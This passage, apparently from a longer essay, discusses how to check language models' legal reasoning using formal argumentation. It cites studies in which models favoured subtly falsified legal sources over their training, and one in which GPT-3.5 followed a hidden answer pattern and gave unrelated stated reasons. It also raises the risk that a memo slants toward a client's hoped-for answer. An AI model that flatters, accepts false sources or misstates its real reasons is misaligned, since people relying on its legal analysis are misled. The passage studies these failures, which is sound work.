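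The judges had to say who should win, not whether an argument was sound, so these figures don't measure how often they missed faults. They do point to an advantage of a symbolic engine, which computes the same grounded extension whatever order the arguments are entered in and however well they are written. A persuasive brief might still influence the model that translates it, and nobody appears to have tested this.

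Another risk is that a model will accept a false legal source. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models legal sources with subtle changes, such as a different effective date or a wider scope. The prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading material, but they tended to follow the altered sources over what they had learned in training, and larger models did so more. A model that checks a brief without looking up the law could accept a misquoted statute in the same way.

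### Three uses for formal models

*On Evaluating Legal-Reasoning Capabilities of Generative AI* (Prakken, 2024) reviews thirteen studies of legal reasoning by language models. Those that tested an explicit method of reasoning almost always tested simple deduction from rules, with no exceptions or competing arguments. Prakken sees three roles for the field's richer models of reasoning.

The first use of a formal argumentation method is to guide prompts, as HYPO's three steps did in the precedent experiments. A fixed structure shows the reviewer where to look for the response and the rebuttal, but GPT-4o could still fill it with a baseless analogy.

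Formal models can also set the standard for judging a language model's output, which is their most important role for a reviewer. Prakken's inaugural lecture, *Can Computers Argue Like a Lawyer?* (2024), divides the work much as Sartor does: lawyers judge the premises, while logic and argumentation theory provide the tests for the step from premises to conclusion.

In the third role, a symbolic system does the reasoning and a language model translates between it and the user. Prakken prefers this design because experts can inspect the system's legal knowledge and its method of reasoning separately, whereas with a language model they can usually test only the output. But the reviewer also has to check the language model's translation.

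The lecture also advised against using generative AI where serious personal or legal interests are at stake until sound research showed it was reliable. Much of the evidence for this advice came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which current models far surpass. The lecture's other criticism is less dated: nobody had a proper method for validating generated legal arguments.

### Stated reasons and actual reasons

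All these checks examine the argument the model wrote, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. Prakken describes an experiment by Turpin and others in which GPT-3.5 was given a series of multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. It then tended to choose A even when B was right, and gave a reason unrelated to the pattern.

One response is that this doesn't matter in law, because the parties, the appeal courts and the public assess a decision by its justification. The objection is that when the law allows more than one decision, bias should not determine which one the court chooses, or which evidence and arguments it includes. Prakken adds that the objection arguably applies even more to documents that argue one party's case, such as briefs.

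The objection is strong for a judgment. The fifteen appeals had divided experienced judges, so a competent writer could probably justify either result, and both justifications might pass a formal check. But if the winner depended on whose argument the model read first, the losing party would have a legitimate complaint. No examination of the stated reasons could reveal that dependence, though rerunning the case with the order reversed might.

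The court has less reason to care why a model chose the arguments in a brief, because an advocate is supposed to start from the conclusion the client wants and the opponent will attack any weak arguments. Prakken's point is more persuasive from the client's side. If a bias led the model to leave out the client's best argument, the opponent has no reason to mention it, and a check of the remaining arguments won't find it.

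No opponent or appeal court tests an internal memo. Brack's managers would use theirs to decide whether to settle, so they need to know how likely Brack is to win, not just whether a sound argument for it exists. If the lawyer told the model which answer the company hoped for, the memo could pass every check and still mislead them. A sensible precaution is to ask for a second memo that argues for Halden, in a separate conversation, and to put both through the same check. The program would then have at least some of Halden's objections in its graph.
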